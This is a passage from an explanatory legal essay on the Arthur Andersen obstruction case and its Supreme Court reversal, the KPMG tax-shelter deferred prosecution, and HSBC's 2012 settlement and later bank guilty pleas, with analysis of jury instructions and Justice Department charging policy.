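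The jurors did not need that ruling, because they all agreed on Temple. Their reason surprised both sides. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Andersen Found Guilty of Obstruction* (2002), four jurors told reporters that they had convicted because of an e-mail Temple sent to Duncan on October 16, the day Enron announced its losses, and that the shredding had not been the key factor.

Enron had described about $1 billion in charges as "non-recurring", which Andersen's accountants thought could mislead investors. Duncan wrote in a memo that he had warned Enron about the phrase. Temple suggested that he remove wording that implied Andersen had found the announcement misleading. According to the text printed by the Los Angeles Times (2002), she also asked him to delete her name because it might make her a witness, which she wrote she would "prefer to avoid".

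Prosecutors had used this e-mail to show that Andersen feared an investigation. They had not argued that the edit was itself a crime, and the indictment did not mention it. The Southeast Missourian's *Jury wouldn't have convicted Enron auditor* reported that the jurors had listed five possible culprits and crossed off Duncan despite his guilty plea. Thompson (2002), in *Statement of Deputy Attorney General Larry Thompson on the Arthur Andersen Verdict*, said that the verdict proved Andersen had obstructed the investigation by destroying tons of paper, but the jurors' account does not support that claim.

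The jury's reasoning can be defended. A week after predicting an SEC investigation, Temple persuaded a colleague to alter a document that the SEC would have wanted to read. Landsman suggests that she feared the word "misleading" would oblige Andersen to report Enron to the SEC. *Brief of Amicus Curiae National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers* (Dratel, Weiner and colleagues, 2005), which supported Andersen, answers that lawyers edit drafts every day, and that keeping her name out of the memo also protected the confidentiality of legal advice. Prosecutors never charged her. Whether her e-mail was a crime depended on what "corruptly" meant. One juror, Wanda McKay, told the New York Times that the judge's instructions had left no way to acquit.

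### The instructions

Federal courts keep model jury instructions, called pattern instructions, for common crimes. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, had one for section 1503, an older obstruction law that also contains the word "corruptly". Harmon started from that instruction, but the prosecutors persuaded her to change it over the defence's objections.

| | Pattern instruction | Instruction to the Andersen jury |
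|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Acting "knowingly and dishonestly" | Having "an improper purpose" |
| What the accused must intend | To "subvert or undermine" the integrity of a proceeding | To "subvert, undermine, or impede" the fact-finding ability of a proceeding |

Removing "dishonestly" meant the jury did not have to find deceit. Adding "impede" mattered at least as much, because a person can impede an inquiry just by making it slower or harder. Harmon also told the jurors they could convict even if Andersen "honestly and sincerely believed that its conduct was lawful", as long as it had acted corruptly and meant to keep documents from a proceeding. An investigation counted as a proceeding even if it had not yet begun.

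### Why the Fifth Circuit affirmed

A three-judge Fifth Circuit panel unanimously upheld the conviction in June 2004. Andersen had mainly argued that the jury instruction made the word "corruptly" redundant. The law already required an intent to keep documents from a proceeding, so "corruptly" added nothing if it meant only an intent to impede that proceeding.

Higginbotham replied that a company with a routine document policy intends some papers to be unavailable in any future case, but that this does not mean it intends to undermine an investigation. He thought it much easier to see an improper purpose when a company suddenly enforces a neglected policy because "it sees the investigators around the corner". Most appeals courts had also read "corruptly" as "with an improper purpose", and Congress had said in 1988 that it wanted witnesses to have the same protection as under section 1503.

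Andersen had also asked for an instruction that the jury could convict only if the firm knew its conduct was wrongful. Higginbotham treated this as a claim of ignorance of the law, which is generally no defence. He wrote that a person could have an improper purpose without knowing that the act was illegal.

Higginbotham was less certain about Andersen's last argument, that a conviction required the firm to have had a particular proceeding in mind. Without such a rule, the argument went, companies might be convicted merely for having a document policy. He conceded that this was "not without force", but he saw no such danger here, since the whole trial had been about the SEC.

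The weakest step in his argument concerned the word "impede". He defined it as to interfere with or get in the way of, and said it implied more guilt than merely wanting to make documents unavailable. It is hard to see why, since a manager who makes documents unavailable to an investigator has, by that definition, got in the investigator's way.

### The Supreme Court's two holdings

The Supreme Court took the case because appeals courts disagreed about the section. On May 31, 2005, it unanimously reversed the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*.

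Chief Justice William Rehnquist began by observing that most persuasion is harmless. A mother may advise her son to use his right to silence, and a lawyer may advise a client to withhold confidential papers. Neither does anything wrong, although both mean to keep information from the government. Companies commonly adopt document policies partly for the same purpose, and a manager may ordinarily tell staff to follow them.

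Rehnquist concluded that the missing element was consciousness of wrongdoing, meaning that the accused must know the conduct is wrongful. He based this on the grammar of the statute. "Knowingly" applied to "corruptly persuades", and "corruptly" normally means wrongfully or immorally, so only a person aware of doing wrong could "knowingly" persuade someone "corruptly". The government had doubted that Congress would write such an inelegant phrase, but Rehnquist replied that long experience had not taught the justices to share that doubt.

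The jury instructions had not required awareness of wrongdoing. Rehnquist found it "striking" how little culpability they required, and cited the sentence telling jurors they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful. He also used much the same dictionary definition of "impede" as Higginbotham but drew the opposite conclusion. Anyone who innocently persuades another person to withhold information from the government gets in its way, so in such cases the instruction on "corruptly" excluded nobody from liability.

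The jury instruction listed "subvert, undermine, or impede" as alternatives, so a juror could find an improper purpose based on "impede" alone. The government had argued that a jury which found an improper purpose had already found a basic consciousness of wrongdoing. That would have been a good argument if the instruction had listed only "subvert" and "undermine".

The Court also held that the persuasion must be linked to a particular proceeding, a requirement lawyers call a nexus. The government relied on the rule that a proceeding need not be pending, but Rehnquist answered that it must at least be foreseen. Someone who tells staff to shred documents under a policy is not a corrupt persuader unless he has in mind a particular proceeding in which the documents might matter. The Court had applied a similar rule in 1995 in the case of a man who lied to an FBI agent, because prosecutors could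 not show he knew the lie was likely to reach a grand jury.

The opinion did not settle whether the accused must have known that the act was illegal or only that it was wrong. Rehnquist declined to explore the "outer limits" of the new element, and he did not say that prosecutors must prove the accused knew which law the conduct broke. How much a company must have known is also a central issue in the laws on false reports by AI developers.

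### One e-mail under each test

Suppose a regulator asks a client of an accounting firm for documents, and the manager of the audit hears about it. She e-mails her staff, "Please make sure your files comply with our retention policy", and they shred their drafts. She would rather the regulator did not read the drafts, but she sincerely believes that the policy allows staff to discard them until the firm itself receives a subpoena, and that doing so is proper.

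If the jury believed the manager, it should acquit her under the pattern instruction, because she was not dishonest. The same jury could convict her under Harmon's instruction, because she meant to make the regulator's work harder, which is enough for "impede", and her sincere belief would not protect her. Under the Supreme Court's test, prosecutors could prove the link to a particular proceeding, since she had the regulator's inquiry in mind, but they could not prove consciousness of wrongdoing, so the jury should acquit.

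If the manager instead knew that the policy forbade shredding during an investigation, and sent the e-mail to get rid of the drafts before anyone asked for them, a jury could convict her under all three tests.

The required link matters most when no inquiry is expected. A manager might send the same e-mail every January, partly because fewer papers mean fewer problems with some future regulator. On a literal reading of Harmon's instruction, a jury could convict even this manager, because the proceeding did not need to have begun, but the Supreme Court's requirement of a link rules out that conviction.

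Temple's conduct falls between these examples. Her notes would have made the link fairly easy to prove, at least for the SEC's investigation of Enron. Whether she knew she was doing wrong was much more disputable. She knew that an investigation was likely, and the policy itself called for staff to preserve documents when litigation was threatened. But her e-mail to Odom openly recommended following the firm's written rules, and a lawyer who thought she was hiding evidence might have left less of a record.

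### What the reversal left undecided

The Supreme Court reversed Andersen's conviction in 2005 because the jury had received a faulty definition of the crime, and it sent the case back for further proceedings. The justices did not find the firm innocent or rule that the evidence was too weak, so prosecutors could have tried it again with correct instructions.

A second jury might well have convicted Andersen, though the stricter test would have made a conviction less likely. Jurors could have heard Duncan explain why he gave the order, and seen that the shredding increased within days of the SEC's letter. But the first jury had put little weight on either Duncan's testimony or the shredding, and had taken ten days to convict even under instructions that made the prosecutors' task easier.

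There was also little left to punish, because the firm's audit practice had closed before Harmon imposed the maximum fine and probation that prosecutors had announced with the indictment. On December 5, 2005, the Fifth Circuit returned the case to Houston in *United States v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2005) so that the government could ask to dismiss the indictment. Andersen did not oppose the request, and the case ended without a second trial.

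The ruling also undermined Duncan's guilty plea to witness tampering, which he had entered before the Supreme Court explained what prosecutors had to prove. A judge allowed him to withdraw the plea in December 2005, leaving no conviction for the shredding.

### The new obstruction laws

By then Congress had made such cases easier to prosecute. In July 2002, it responded to Enron and other accounting scandals by passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created two new crimes. Neither could apply to Andersen, because the Constitution forbids punishing people under a criminal law passed after they acted.

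Section 1519 makes it a crime to knowingly destroy, alter or falsify a record with the intent to obstruct a matter within the jurisdiction of a federal agency. It also covers destruction "in relation to or contemplation of" such a matter. The maximum prison term is 20 years, twice the maximum under the section used against Andersen. Section 1512(c) applies to anyone who "corruptly" destroys a document to keep it out of an official proceeding. Under both laws, prosecutors can charge the person who did the shredding without proving that one person persuaded another to do it.

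Clement and colleagues predicted that most federal prosecutors would now use section 1519 for document destruction, and argued that the Andersen case was therefore hardly worth the Supreme Court's time. The new section weakens the defence that succeeded in Andersen because it omits the word "corruptly". The manager who sincerely trusted her firm's policy would be at greater risk under section 1519, because she knew that her staff would destroy the drafts and wanted to keep them from the regulator.

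The Supreme Court later narrowed both laws, but not in ways that would help a firm in Andersen's position. *Yates v. United States* (2015) concerned a fishing captain whose crew threw undersized grouper overboard after an inspector had told him to keep them as evidence. Prosecutors charged him under section 1519, which covers any "tangible object" as well as records and documents. The justices overturned his conviction by five votes to four, and the leading opinion limited the phrase to objects used to record or preserve information.

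*Fischer v. United States* (2024) arose from the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. Prosecutors had charged rioters under the second half of section 1512(c), which punishes anyone who "otherwise" obstructs an official proceeding. The justices ruled six to three that this part covers only impairing, or attempting to impair, the records, documents, objects or other things used in the proceeding. Audit papers and e-mails remain covered by both laws.

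## KPMG in 2005: a large auditor spared indictment

While Congress rewrote the obstruction laws, the Department of Justice revised its guidance on when to charge a company. Larry Thompson, who had announced Andersen's indictment, signed the new version on January 20, 2003. In August 2005 federal prosecutors made a deferred prosecution agreement with KPMG, one of the four large accounting firms left after Andersen's collapse. KPMG admitted to a years-long tax fraud that cost the government billions of dollars but avoided a conviction.

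### The Thompson memorandum

Thompson mainly wanted prosecutors to check whether companies were really cooperating. In the memorandum, the Department of Justice complained that too many companies claimed to help investigators while hindering them.

He kept the eight factors in Holder's 1999 guidance and added a ninth, whether prosecuting the individuals responsible would be enough. He also widened the factor on collateral consequences, adding harm to pension holders and the "impact on the public arising from the prosecution". For a large auditor, the affected public could include the companies and investors who relied on its work.

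Thompson wrote little about deferral. He said prosecutors could consider "pretrial diversion", a general name for it, but only under the test Holder had set for non-prosecution agreements. He did not recommend deferral as a way to spare innocent employees.

In *United States v. Stein*, the later case against KPMG's former partners, a federal judge called Thompson's memorandum a modest revision of Holder's in many respects (Kaplan 2006). But prosecutors had to consider Thompson's factors, while Holder's had been optional. This gave new force to a passage Thompson had copied from Holder, which allowed prosecutors to treat a company's payment of its employees' legal fees as a sign that it was protecting the guilty, unless state law required the payment.

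Defence lawyers did not see the new guidance as a promise of leniency. In *Mixed Messages from Justice*, O'Connor and Welsh (2004) took the Andersen case as proof that prosecutors would charge any organisation, no matter how large it was or how severe the collateral consequences.

### The tax shelters

From 1996, KPMG sold tax shelters to wealthy people who wanted at least $10 million or $20 million in losses to set against their income. The client paid KPMG, law firms and others a percentage of the loss in return for a series of transactions that produced the loss on paper and an opinion letter defending the loss if the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) questioned it. In a shelter called BLIPS, the transactions included loans that were supposedly for investment. Prosecutors said these loans were shams and that at least one of the banks had never funded them.

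The IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005), a joint announcement with the Department of Justice, reports that the firm admitted falsely describing the transactions in its letters as genuine investments, failing to register the shelters as the law required, and making sham claims of attorney-client privilege to hide them. The fraud generated at least $11 billion in false losses and cost the government at least $2.5 billion in tax. Prosecutors also alleged that KPMG's leaders had approved the shelters after the firm's own tax experts warned that they were close to frivolous and might lead to a criminal investigation.

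Two of KPMG's rivals, Ernst & Young and PricewaterhouseCoopers, settled with the government over tax shelters for as much as $20 million, according to The New York Sun's *KPMG Set To Pay $456M To Avoid Prosecution*. KPMG resisted at first, and in July 2002 the government had to ask a court to enforce nine IRS summonses. After a hostile Senate hearing in November 2003, the firm changed course, hiring Robert Bennett, a prominent defence lawyer, and removing three senior partners from their posts. By then the IRS was about to refer the case to criminal prosecutors. In 2005, before the settlement, KPMG publicly took full responsibility for its former partners' unlawful conduct, according to JURIST's *KPMG reaches $456 million settlement to avoid prosecution for tax fraud* (2005).

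### The agreement of August 2005

On August 29, 2005, prosecutors charged KPMG with one count of conspiracy to defraud the IRS and agreed to defer the case until the end of 2006. KPMG agreed to pay $456 million:

| Part of the payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Civil fines for failing to register the shelters | $100 million |
| KPMG's fees from the four shelters in the case | $128 million |
| Restitution for taxes the IRS could no longer collect, because KPMG had held back documents until the deadline passed | $228 million |

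The total was about three and a half times the fees, but less than a fifth of the lost tax. The IRS recovered much of the rest from the clients, who had by then paid more than $3.7 billion in a civil settlement programme for BLIPS and similar shelters.

KPMG also had to close two parts of its tax practice, including the one that advised wealthy individuals. It could no longer sell ready-made tax products, and it faced limits on charging fees not based on hours worked. Richard Breeden, a former SEC chairman, became its monitor for three years, after which the IRS would supervise the tax practice for two more. If KPMG broke the terms, prosecutors could extend the agreement or revive the charge.

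The agreement also protected KPMG's right to audit public companies, which a guilty verdict would have taken away, according to Accounting Today's *KPMG settles tax shelter case*. On the same day, the SEC's chief accountant confirmed that the commission did not need to act, because the shelters lay outside the firm's audit practice and the violations did not fall under the securities laws (Nicolaisen, 2005, *Statement of Donald Nicolaisen, SEC Chief Accountant, Regarding KPMG LLP Agreement*). In March 2002, Andersen had wanted an assurance about its right to audit but had not received one.

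KPMG complied with the agreement. In January 2007 Judge Loretta Preska dismissed the charge at the prosecutors' request, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG*. Breeden's term had more than a year left.

### How far Andersen's collapse influenced the decision

Officials gave a general reason for sparing KPMG. In *Prepared Remarks of Attorney General Alberto R. Gonzales at the Press Conference*, Gonzales (2005) said a conviction can hurt innocent workers and "can even have an impact on the national economy". He did not mention Andersen or the number of large auditors. Rediff (2005) observed that he and other officials avoided linking the deal to earlier cases.

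KPMG's lawyers were more direct. At their first meeting with prosecutors, on February 25, 2004, Bennett said that an indictment would put the firm out of business, which Kaplan took as an obvious reference to Andersen. FEE, a free-market think tank, adds that Bennett warned that the country would be left with only three big accounting firms. In March 2005 David Kelley, the US Attorney in Manhattan, told the firm that a non-prosecution agreement was unlikely and that he had seen better cooperation from other big companies. KPMG then appealed to his superior, Deputy Attorney General James Comey. According to ABA Journal's *Posturing Shown in KPMG Notes*, Bennett told Comey that an indictment would start a "death spiral" and that the firm's failure would disrupt the national economy.

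Gonzales's later remark about the economy echoes that argument, so the department had at least heard the case for protecting KPMG. But none of these statements shows that Comey or Gonzales spared KPMG because an indictment would have left only three large auditors. That claim comes from commentators. The CFO's *Too big to fall?* (2005) said there was "no doubt" that KPMG had benefited from a change in attitude since Andersen's demise. CorpWatch's *KPMG Partners Lucked Out* argued that no sensible person would now risk indicting one of the four remaining firms.

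The timing also leaves room to speculate that the reversal of Andersen's conviction helped KPMG, although the justices had ruled on jury instructions for witness tampering, which had no bearing on a tax conspiracy. The Supreme Court ruled on May 31, 2005. Bennett met Comey thirteen days later, and KPMG signed its agreement three months after the ruling. Russell Mokhiber, a critic of corporate settlements, wrote while KPMG was still negotiating that the reversal and several acquittals had put prosecutors on the defensive. In *What to Say to Jack and Jim*, he also described companies as "too big to indict and convict", an early version of "too big to jail". The department stood by its original decision to prosecute Andersen. In *Statement of Acting Assistant Attorney General John C. Richter* (2005), Richter responded to the reversal by insisting that even the most powerful corporations must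 obey the law.

Prosecutors had other reasons to settle. The Thompson memorandum records that the Tax Division strongly preferred to prosecute the individuals responsible for corporate tax crimes rather than the company. KPMG had also removed senior partners and pressured others to talk. And the final deal included a charge, while Kelley had more or less ruled out only an agreement without one.

Concern about the audit market probably played some part, since an argument about the national economy makes little sense for an accounting firm unless its clients would struggle to replace it. Suppose KPMG audits a bank, and two of the other three large firms do work for the bank that would compromise their independence as auditors. If KPMG fails, only one large firm is left to choose from, and the bank may not want it if it already audits the bank's main competitor. The harm from losing an auditor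 grows with each firm that disappears, and Arthur Andersen had already collapsed by 2005.

### The partners' legal fees

Gonzales said that prosecutors would pursue the individuals "to the fullest extent of the law". They charged nine people on the day of the agreement and ten more in October 2005. Seventeen of the nineteen had worked at KPMG, including Jeffrey Stein, its former deputy chairman. Most of these cases later failed because of how prosecutors had treated the firm.

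KPMG had long paid, without limit, the legal costs of partners and employees who got into trouble over their work. It had recently spent more than $20 million defending four partners over its work for Xerox. At the February 2004 meeting, prosecutors asked whether it would do so again. Bennett asked for their view. Shirah Neiman, a senior prosecutor, referred him to the Thompson memorandum and said that misconduct should not be rewarded. Her colleague Justin Weddle added that prosecutors would look at any optional payments "under a microscope", according to a defence lawyer's notes.

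Two weeks later KPMG capped the fees at $400,000 a person. It would pay only those who cooperated with the government, and would stop if they were charged. Prosecutors then told the firm's lawyers whenever someone refused to talk, and the lawyers threatened to cut off that person's fees. Some gave in. KPMG fired others, including Carol Warley, a tax partner who had invoked her right to silence. Before the meeting with Comey, KPMG also stopped paying Stein's lawyers, although it had promised in his severance agreement to cover his defence. A KPMG lawyer testified that the firm thought this would help it with the government.

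The agreement also created a problem for KPMG's indicted former partners. Law Journal Newsletters (2006) objected that KPMG had to stand by a statement of facts that mirrored their indictment. The firm had admitted to the crime they denied and promised to help convict them.

Kaplan ruled in June 2006 that prosecutors had violated the partners' constitutional rights, writing that the government had "held the proverbial gun" to KPMG's head. In July 2007 he dismissed the charges against thirteen of the sixteen KPMG defendants who had not pleaded guilty. His ruling for the District Court for the Southern District of New York, also titled *United States v. Stein*, found that none of the thirteen could afford the defence KPMG would have paid for, even by selling everything they owned. The other three had not shown that KPMG would have paid for their defence, so he sent them to trial with two defendants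 from outside the firm.

The government appealed, and on August 28, 2008 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled against it in *United States v. Stein*. The Sixth Amendment right to a lawyer restricts the government but not private firms, so the judges first had to decide whether the government was responsible for KPMG's policy on fees. They held that it was, because KPMG had acted under the government's "overwhelming influence". Prosecutors argued that the firm had devised the policy itself and that, under the memorandum, paying fees counted against a company only if it was obstructing investigators. The judges replied that a firm facing a fatal indictment would do all it could to please the government. Prosecutors had also told Kaplan in March 2006 that KPMG was free to pay the fees, but the court found that this came too late to restore the defence the partners would have had.

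The ruling shows a problem with the Andersen precedent that the debate about leniency tends to miss. A company that expected to survive a trial could have refused the prosecutors' demands, but KPMG believed it would not survive an indictment, so prosecutors could get almost anything from it without charging it, including help they had no right to demand.

### From the McNulty memorandum to the Filip memorandum

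The fees policy had critics beyond the defence bar. In 2006 Senate testimony published by the Heritage Foundation, Edwin Meese, attorney general under President Reagan, said that the Thompson memorandum put pressure on companies even if no prosecutor mentioned fees, because companies knew that prosecutors had to consider every factor it listed.

In December 2006 Deputy Attorney General Paul McNulty replaced the Thompson memorandum, giving public confidence as one reason in his covering letter. Under the McNulty memorandum, prosecutors could normally no longer hold a company's payment of legal fees against it. They could do so only if the company seemed to be using the payments to impede an investigation and the Deputy Attorney General approved. The change came too late for the KPMG partners, whose fees the firm had stopped paying the year before.

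Mark Filip, McNulty's successor, issued another revision on August 28, 2008, the day the partners won their appeal. The Department of Justice put these principles in its handbook, the United States Attorneys' Manual, for the first time, and made them binding on all federal prosecutors. Three sets of officials had rewritten the rules on cooperation since Andersen's collapse, and each kept the option of deferring a charge.

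### Whether the deal was a good one

The Department of Justice defended such agreements in a fact sheet on the day it announced KPMG's, saying that they ensure a company admits its conduct and agrees to real reforms. KPMG's deal fits that description well. The firm admitted a serious fraud, gave up profitable business and paid more than 900 times the $500,000 fine imposed on Andersen. Its audit clients kept their auditor, and employees who had never sold a tax shelter kept their jobs. A trial might have ended in an acquittal, and a conviction might have left no firm to pay the money or carry out the reforms.

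But the guidance did not clearly favour leniency. Thompson had kept Holder's advice to give less weight to collateral harm where wrongdoing was widespread or top managers knew of it, and prosecutors alleged both at KPMG. IRS Commissioner Mark Everson described such conduct as "theft from the people" (*Statement by IRS Commissioner Mark W. Everson*, 2005). Judged by the seriousness of the crime and the rank of those involved, the case for charging KPMG was at least as strong as the case against Andersen.

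The main objection to sparing KPMG is that the four large auditors could reasonably conclude that they would never be convicted, whatever their partners did. They could still expect to be punished in other ways, since KPMG paid over twenty times as much as the rivals that had settled early, and its former leaders faced prison. The objection is more convincing about the threat of indictment. Peter Henning, a former federal prosecutor who read the notes of the talks, told the New York Times that he did not think the government had been serious about putting KPMG out of business. KPMG could not be sure of that in 2005, only three years after Andersen's collapse, and it gave prosecutors nearly everything they asked for. The next large auditor threatened with indictment would know that KPMG had been spared, and would have more reason than KPMG did to think that prosecutors were bluffing.

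## HSBC in 2012 and the guilty pleas of large banks

In December 2012, seven years after the KPMG agreement, HSBC avoided a conviction by signing a DPA with federal prosecutors. HSBC, a London bank with about 7,200 offices in 85 countries, was much larger than KPMG. The public outcry over the deal helped make "too big to jail" a common phrase. Within two years the Department of Justice was obtaining guilty pleas from banks of similar importance, and those banks stayed open.

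### What HSBC admitted

HSBC's first group of offences concerned drug money. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's press release announcing the deal, *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering* (2012), the bank's American subsidiary had far too few people checking for suspicious payments between 2006 and 2010. Until at least 2009 the subsidiary gave Mexico its lowest risk rating, despite evidence of serious money laundering there. It therefore failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC Mexico, as well as $9.4 billion in purchases of dollar banknotes.

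Those totals measure the bank's negligence, and most of the money may have been legitimate. Prosecutors traced at least $881 million to drug traffickers, including the Sinaloa cartel. The parent company knew that controls in Mexico were poor and did not tell its American subsidiary.

The other offences were more deliberate. From the mid-1990s until September 2006, HSBC let about $660 million in forbidden payments pass through American banks for customers in Iran, Cuba, Sudan, Libya and Burma. Its staff removed the names of countries and customers from payment messages so that American filters would not stop them. Some messages carried notes such as "do not mention our name in NY". The American subsidiary began complaining about the practice in 2001. In 2003 the group's head of compliance acknowledged that altering the messages could lead to a sanctions case, but the bank granted internal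 exemptions that let the practice continue for three more years.

In a separate agreement, HSBC also admitted breaking New York law by falsifying the records of financial institutions in the state, according to *District Attorney Vance Announces $375 Million Settlement with HSBC Bank* (2012), from the Manhattan District Attorney's Office. The office said senior managers had known of the conduct and encouraged it. Under the Department of Justice's guidance, their involvement weakened the argument that collateral consequences justified sparing the bank from prosecution.

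On December 11, 2012, prosecutors charged HSBC with four felonies and deferred the case for five years. The bank forfeited $1.256 billion and paid civil penalties of $500 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which licenses national banks, and $165 million to the Federal Reserve, for a total of about $1.92 billion. HSBC also accepted a monitor and new controls across its worldwide business. It had already replaced almost all of its senior management and taken back bonuses from its top compliance officers. Prosecutors dropped the charges when the five years ended.

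### The debate over a guilty plea

*Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, is the most detailed public account of how prosecutors reached that outcome. It is limited because the staff were investigating a Democratic administration, the committee never formally adopted the report, and the Department of Justice gave the staff no records of its reasoning that they could keep. They relied on e-mails from Treasury officials, who had joined the prosecutors and bank regulators on regular calls about the case.

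On September 4, 2012, Jennifer Shasky, who led the Department of Justice's money-laundering section, said on one of these calls that prosecutors were considering a guilty plea. Her section had recommended one. The staff call this a recommendation to prosecute HSBC, but the plea would apparently have covered only the failure to guard against money laundering, not the sanctions offences. Officials from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's bank regulator, were on the call, and a Treasury official described them as "quite taken aback".

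Six days later George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, wrote to Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, and copied the Treasury Secretary, Timothy Geithner. Osborne suggested that the United States was demanding more from British banks than from American ones. He also warned that prosecuting a bank as important as HSBC could spread financial panic, especially in Europe and Asia.

On the next call, on September 11, the agencies discussed the main danger, which was that HSBC could lose its American charter. An OCC official explained that after a guilty plea the Comptroller would have to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking the charter, and that he could not rule one out. The FSA called HSBC the second most systemically important bank in the world and said that even the threat of revocation could cause "a global financial disaster". It wanted every agency to have contingency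 plans before any prosecution, though it did not argue outright against one. Shasky said her superiors were still strongly considering a prosecution and wanted to understand the collateral consequences.

As with Andersen, the harm people feared most would have come from losing a licence that prosecutors did not control. But HSBC would not have lost its charter automatically, because the Comptroller would have had to begin proceedings and then revoke it. He could have considered whether to do so before any plea. The staff describe no attempt to get an answer from him in advance.

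They also cite no estimate of how likely a disaster was. David Cohen, a senior Treasury official, later testified that the Department of Justice had asked for the Treasury's view and that the Treasury could not offer a "meaningful assessment". The strongest warnings came from British officials, who knew HSBC well but also had an interest in protecting it.

On November 7 HSBC's executives went to Washington to argue against a guilty plea. Eric Holder, by then Attorney General, joined the meeting, and the government offered a DPA on a "take-it-or-leave-it" basis, to be ready for announcement within a week. The bank kept negotiating for another month and won changes. Under the first draft, an executive with a failing compliance score would lose the whole year's bonus. The final version made that only a possibility, and only for senior executives. It also seemed to protect the bank and its staff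 from prosecution over certain payments involving designated terrorists or weapons proliferators that had already been disclosed to the government.

Officials were in a hurry because New York's state bank regulator had settled with another British bank, Standard Chartered, in August without waiting for them. Prosecutors gave HSBC a figure of $375 million for its sanctions offences before the Treasury's sanctions office had finished counting the violations. In November an official in that office wrote that the office would "frame" its own penalty to reach the same number.

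The Republican staff are probably right to conclude that Holder and his colleagues overruled the money-laundering section because they feared the effect on the financial system. The bank admitted the facts, so weak evidence cannot explain the decision, and prosecutors expressed concerns about collateral consequences in e-mails written at the time. But no document in which Holder gives his reasons has become public, and HSBC's new management and promised reforms were also arguments for leniency under the department's guidance.

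### Holder's testimony and his clarification

On March 6, 2013, Senator Chuck Grassley asked Holder about a "too big to jail" mentality and gave HSBC as an example. Holder replied that some institutions had become so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them", because a charge might damage the national or even the world economy. He said this made it harder for the department to seek more appropriate outcomes, and that Congress needed to consider the problem.

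In American Banker's *Transcript* of the exchange, Holder says twice that he is not talking about HSBC. The House staff left out both remarks when they quoted him. His answer is therefore good evidence that the size of banks affected the department's decisions in general, but weaker evidence that it affected the HSBC decision. Lanny Breuer, who ran the department's criminal division during the HSBC negotiations, had already said in 2012 that such economic effects "literally keep me up at night", according to Breslow (2013), in *Eric Holder Backtracks Remarks on "Too Big To Jail"*.

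Holder told a House committee on May 15 that his words had been misconstrued. "Banks are not too big to jail," he said, and the department would bring any case it could prove beyond a reasonable doubt. But he only partly withdrew his earlier remarks, repeating that the possible effects on the financial system sometimes made these cases difficult.

Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee accuse him of misleading Congress, since his answer implied that HSBC was spared because of doubts about proof. His answer was accurate in a narrow sense, because prosecutors did file charges against the bank, but they never sought the conviction his critics had wanted.

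The Intercept's *Eric Holder's Longtime Excuse for Not Prosecuting Banks Just Crashed and Burned* (2016) used the House findings to attack Holder's broader claim that prosecutors lacked the evidence to charge big banks over the 2007 financial crisis. The HSBC e-mails do not settle that question because they concern drug money and sanctions. Proving that bankers knowingly sold bad mortgages would have required different evidence.

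### The guilty pleas from 2014 to 2024

In a video message in May 2014, Holder said that no company was too big to jail and that prosecutors should work closely with regulators before charging a bank. Credit Suisse pleaded guilty two weeks later, and other banks later did the same.

| Date | Who pleaded guilty | Crime | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | Credit Suisse | Helping Americans evade tax | About $2.6 billion in all |
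| June 2014 | BNP Paribas | Moving money for Sudan, Iran and Cuba in breach of sanctions | Nearly $9 billion in all |
| May 2015 | Citicorp, JPMorgan Chase, Barclays and Royal Bank of Scotland | Conspiring to manipulate the exchange rate between the dollar and the euro | More than $2.5 billion in criminal fines |
| May 2015 | UBS | Manipulating benchmark interest rates | $203 million criminal fine |
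| October 2024 | TD Bank and its American holding company | Failing to guard against money laundering, and conspiracy to launder money | About $3 billion in all |

UBS signed a non-prosecution agreement in 2012 over its manipulation of interest rates. Prosecutors decided that its later conduct in the currency market had broken the agreement, so they cancelled it and made the bank plead guilty to the original crime. Such cancellations are rare, but this one showed that a company could still be convicted after signing a non-prosecution agreement.

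HSBC and TD Bank both neglected their checks on suspicious payments, and drug traffickers used both banks to launder money. HSBC avoided a conviction in 2012, but TD Bank was convicted in 2024.

### How the banks kept their licences

Banks could survive these pleas because prosecutors and regulators worked out the consequences beforehand. They first had to identify those consequences, which for a large bank could include a hearing on its charter, a ban on managing mutual funds and the loss of a simplified procedure for selling new shares and bonds. The bank could also lose, for ten years, a special status that makes it much easier to manage pension money.

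Prosecutors could then limit the damage by choosing which company to charge and with which offence. In the currency cases, Citicorp and JPMorgan Chase & Co. pleaded guilty as holding companies, so the banks that held customers' deposits were not convicted. In TD Bank's case, the holding company admitted failures in the anti-money-laundering programme, and the bank itself pleaded guilty to conspiracy. The choice matters because federal law provides for hearings on a bank's charter after convictions for particular offences.

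While the plea was still under negotiation, the bank's lawyers asked each agency to waive the remaining consequences. The SEC could let the bank keep managing mutual funds, and the Department of Labor could let it keep its pension business. Prosecutors could not grant these waivers, but they could wait to announce the plea until the bank knew whether it would get the most urgent ones. In the 2015 cases, the SEC issued several waivers as the pleas became public.

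The Department of Labor took longer to grant exemptions because it had to invite public comment. The pension ban took effect only when a court entered judgment, so a gap between plea and sentence gave the department time to act. Credit Suisse pleaded guilty in May 2014 and was sentenced in November, by which time it had a temporary exemption. The banks in the currency cases were not sentenced until January 2017.

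The banks had time to make these arrangements, unlike Andersen, which had only days to seek a waiver that the SEC would not promise.

Bourjaily objects that prosecutors get around Congress's rules when they help a company avoid the collateral consequences of a crime. He was criticising DPAs, and his objection is weaker against waivers, because Congress gave the SEC and the Department of Labor the power to grant exemptions. But an agency that must decide just before a plea knows that a refusal could ruin the deal or damage the bank. Kara Stein, an SEC commissioner, dissented from the 2015 waivers because she thought that letting banks with long records of violations carry on as usual was dangerous for investors.

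### Conviction without collapse

None of these eight banking groups failed because of its plea. Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, nine years after its plea, but only after other losses and scandals had driven its depositors away. A large financial company can therefore survive a conviction, even if its business depends on licences and public confidence.

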